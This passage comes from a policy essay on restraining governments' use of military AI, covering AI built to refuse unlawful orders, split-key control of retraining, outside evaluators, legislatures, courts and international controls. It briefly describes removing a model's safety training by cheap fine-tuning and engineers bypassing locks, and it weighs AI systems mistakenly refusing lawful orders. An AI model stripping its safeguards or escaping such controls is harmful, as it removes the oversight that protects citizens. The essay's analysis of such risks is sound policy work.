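Military AI that refuses criminal orders could work where punishment after the event does not. An official who orders a crime may have legal immunity or expect a pardon, but neither would help him if the AI refused to carry out the order. Its refusal would serve the same purpose as a soldier's, and losing that check makes AI-enabled coups easier.

An AI designed to refuse illegal orders would have to decide what the law is, and the government employs lawyers who could tell it that an order is legal. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, a technique that makes him feel he is drowning. The department withdrew its main legal opinion on torture in 2004. An AI that deferred to the government's lawyers would have gone along with the interrogations. If it deferred only to courts, it would often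 have no ruling on the order it was given.

An AI designed to refuse unlawful orders would also refuse some lawful ones by mistake. Suppose an army's AI receives a million orders a year, of which ten are unlawful. If it refuses nine of those and one in a thousand of the lawful orders, it makes about 1,000 mistaken refusals and nine justified ones. Commanders would demand a way to override refusals, and anyone planning an abuse would use it. It might be better to send each refused order to a reviewer outside the chain of command, with a faster procedure for units under attack than for operations at home.

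An AI that follows the law would enforce oppressive laws efficiently. Under South Africa's pass laws, a policeman could pretend not to notice that someone lacked the right papers, but a camera system linked to the courts would make no such exceptions. Designers could require the AI to refuse certain acts even when they are legal, such as firing on an unarmed crowd. That would protect people under bad governments, but someone would have to write the list, and the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies would apply even more strongly. In a democracy, a short list approved by the legislature would answer most of that complaint.

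AI systems trained to refuse orders to attack a government's own people could restrain that government even after its military advantage became decisive, because it would depend on those systems for force. The restraint would last only as long as nobody could retrain the systems. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi removed much of the safety training from an OpenAI model by retraining it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. That model is obsolete, and developers have since worked on making safeguards harder to remove, but a government with its own copy of a model and its own engineers could spend far more on removing them.

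American procurement law may also discourage suppliers from building military AI that refuses illegal orders. Under the Washington court's reading, a company that trains its model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorised is manipulating the product, even if its intentions are good. Training a model to refuse orders it assesses as illegal could therefore count as manipulation. If the ruling stands, law-following military AI will probably need an act of Congress that requires it.

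### Splitting control among several people

A government could make retraining harder by requiring several people to approve it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret among people so that a chosen number of them can reconstruct it together, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person knows one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the secret, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require more people, the method uses a curve that takes more points to determine. The secret could be a key required to give a model new instructions or to operate armed machines inside the country.

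Requiring more keys makes unlawful orders less likely to be approved, but it does the same to lawful ones. Suppose there are five keyholders who decide independently. Each has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order and a 95 per cent chance of being available and approving a lawful one.

| Keys required | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Almost 100% |
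| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 77% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to approve an order would stop most abuses and almost no lawful orders, if the keyholders decide independently. If a president appoints all five and can dismiss them, they may all do as the president says, and requiring three approvals would then be little safer than requiring one. Having the legislature or the courts choose some of the keyholders would help.

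Using multiple suppliers can add a similar safeguard if an attack needs approval from two models built by different companies, because the government must then corrupt both. But if the government can choose whichever supplier agrees, having several makes it easier to get round one supplier's refusal. The benefit of requiring two approvals would be smaller if both companies had trained their models on similar data and by similar methods, because the models might then share faults.

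Splitting the keys to military AI among several people works only for machines that need a key to operate. Engineers with access to a running system might copy the model without its lock, and technicians might rewire a drone to bypass its own. Misuse would therefore require several people to conspire, including some with technical skills, instead of one person deciding alone. This is weaker protection than reluctant soldiers provided, but it could still work once a government no longer needs soldiers to use force.

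### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could test models for hidden loyalties and check which employees can use versions without safeguards. They would need the right to report their findings to someone outside the company, and protection from dismissal for doing so.

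Placing evaluators at AI companies is more promising against a power grab by a company executive than against one by a government. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so an evaluator at Anthropic's offices could not see it either. To detect misuse by a government, evaluators would have to work inside its classified systems and report to people its leaders did not control. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises do not provide for that.

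The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar limit. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

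The accord's reported terms cover how companies control themselves, not how the government uses their products. Auditors might still find that someone had tampered with a model before delivery, which would help everyone, including the president. But an overseer whom the president appoints and can dismiss will not reliably restrain the president. A company could also leave the accord at any time, and the Pentagon could replace a company that took it more seriously than officials wanted.

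### Legislatures and courts

The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. The framers feared standing armies, and unpaid soldiers would soon go home. An autonomous force would be expensive to build but might then need only electricity, storage and repairs. Congress would therefore have the most influence before it had paid for the machines. It could limit how many could be used domestically, divide command over them and require every order to be logged in a record that commanders could not alter.

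Legislators also need information, and the president can make it harder to get. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* notes that Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information about their work and to coordinate their responses with the White House. Contractors that want more federal work will be careful about what they tell Congress. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill that would cover incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Mandatory reports would be more useful than answers to individual requests, because Congress cannot ask about programmes it does not know exist.

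Courts have recently limited the use of troops inside the United States. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a legal challenge continued. Eight days later he announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. As in the steel case of 1952, the president complied, so nobody learned whether the troops would have obeyed him or the judges.

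Designers could make a court's order harder to ignore by building armed machines that stop operating inside the country after, say, 48 hours unless several keyholders, including a judge or a legislator, renew their permission. A president who wanted to keep using the machines would then need other people's agreement, whereas under ordinary rules his opponents would have to find a way to stop them. But if a foreign attack killed or cut off the keyholders, the machines could shut down when the country needed them. Limiting the rule to domestic operations would reduce that risk but not remove it, since an invaded country may need to defend its own cities.

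### A taboo, or control shared between countries

In his January essay, Amodei proposed an international taboo against the worst uses of AI. He suggested treating some of those uses, including mass surveillance with powerful AI, as crimes against humanity. The main precedent is the taboo on poison gas, which most armies have respected since 1918.

Gas also shows how international rules can fail to protect people from their own government. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned chemical weapons "in war", so it was doubtful whether it covered a ruler who gassed his own villagers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries signed from 1993, closed that gap by banning these weapons in all circumstances. It still lets police use tear gas on rioters, although it forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. Negotiators at the United Nations have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous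 weapons under a treaty about armed conflict, and rules made there might not apply to police drones. A taboo meant to protect people from their own government would have to cover domestic use explicitly.

Even an explicit ban may fail, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did in Syria, whose government Russia protected in the Security Council. A state with a decisive military advantage would not need a protector. A taboo against turning military AI on citizens could then influence events only by making some of the state's own engineers or officers unwilling to take part. The taboo would matter most before automation was complete, while the state still needed those people.

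Under shared control, foreign governments could block a government from using military AI on its own people, rather than only object. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted sixty American Thor nuclear missiles, and a launch required one key from a British officer and another from an American. Countries that built an advanced AI system together could similarly require keys from several governments to retrain it or to use it for military purposes.

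Another model for sharing control is Intelsat, the international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61 per cent of the shares, and a later agreement capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The United States accepted less control as other members used the system more. But satellites are of little use without ground stations in many countries, whereas a country that hosted an AI data centre could send troops to seize it and then use it alone. To make seizure pointless, the partners would have to place essential parts in other countries or ensure that each partner had a comparable system. Either arrangement would prevent any single government from having a decisive advantage, which is the main reason to share control.

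The leading country would probably be reluctant to share its lead in AI, as the United States was in 1946 when it insisted on keeping its atomic bombs until international control was working. A country that expects that lead to become decisive has even less reason to share it, unless it fears an attack before then or doubts that it can control the technology alone.

### Restraints an authoritarian holder might adopt

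Authoritarian rulers fear their own subordinates, so they have reasons of their own to adopt some of these measures.

| Restraint | Why an authoritarian ruler might want it | Whom it would mainly protect |
|---|---|---|
| Several keyholders | No general or engineer could seize the machines alone | The ruler or the ruling group |
| Several suppliers | One company could not disable or betray the whole force | The ruler |
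| Law-following AI | Local commanders could not give orders against official policy | The population, but only as far as the regime's laws do |
| International inspection | Rivals would have less reason to attack first | Foreign countries |

The Soviet Union divided part of its nuclear command among three officials. From the 1980s the party leader, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a terminal for authorising a launch, although outsiders have never established for certain how many of them had to agree. A committee that shared control of military AI in the same way would give the population a little protection, because one member could not use the AI without persuading some of the others.

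Suppliers are much less likely to refuse an authoritarian government. CEPA points out that Chinese law requires companies to support the state's security aims, so a Chinese company in Anthropic's position could not lawfully have refused. An authoritarian government could appoint technically excellent evaluators, but they would report to the officials they were supposed to check. Courts that answer to the ruling party have the same conflict of interest.

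A personalist dictator would probably reject even the keyholders, since they could use their keys to bargain with him or remove him. A collective leadership might accept them for that very reason. Xi Jinping's successors might want to divide control of military AI for the same reason Mao's successors limited personal rule. They would be most likely to agree on this before they knew which of them would end up in charge.
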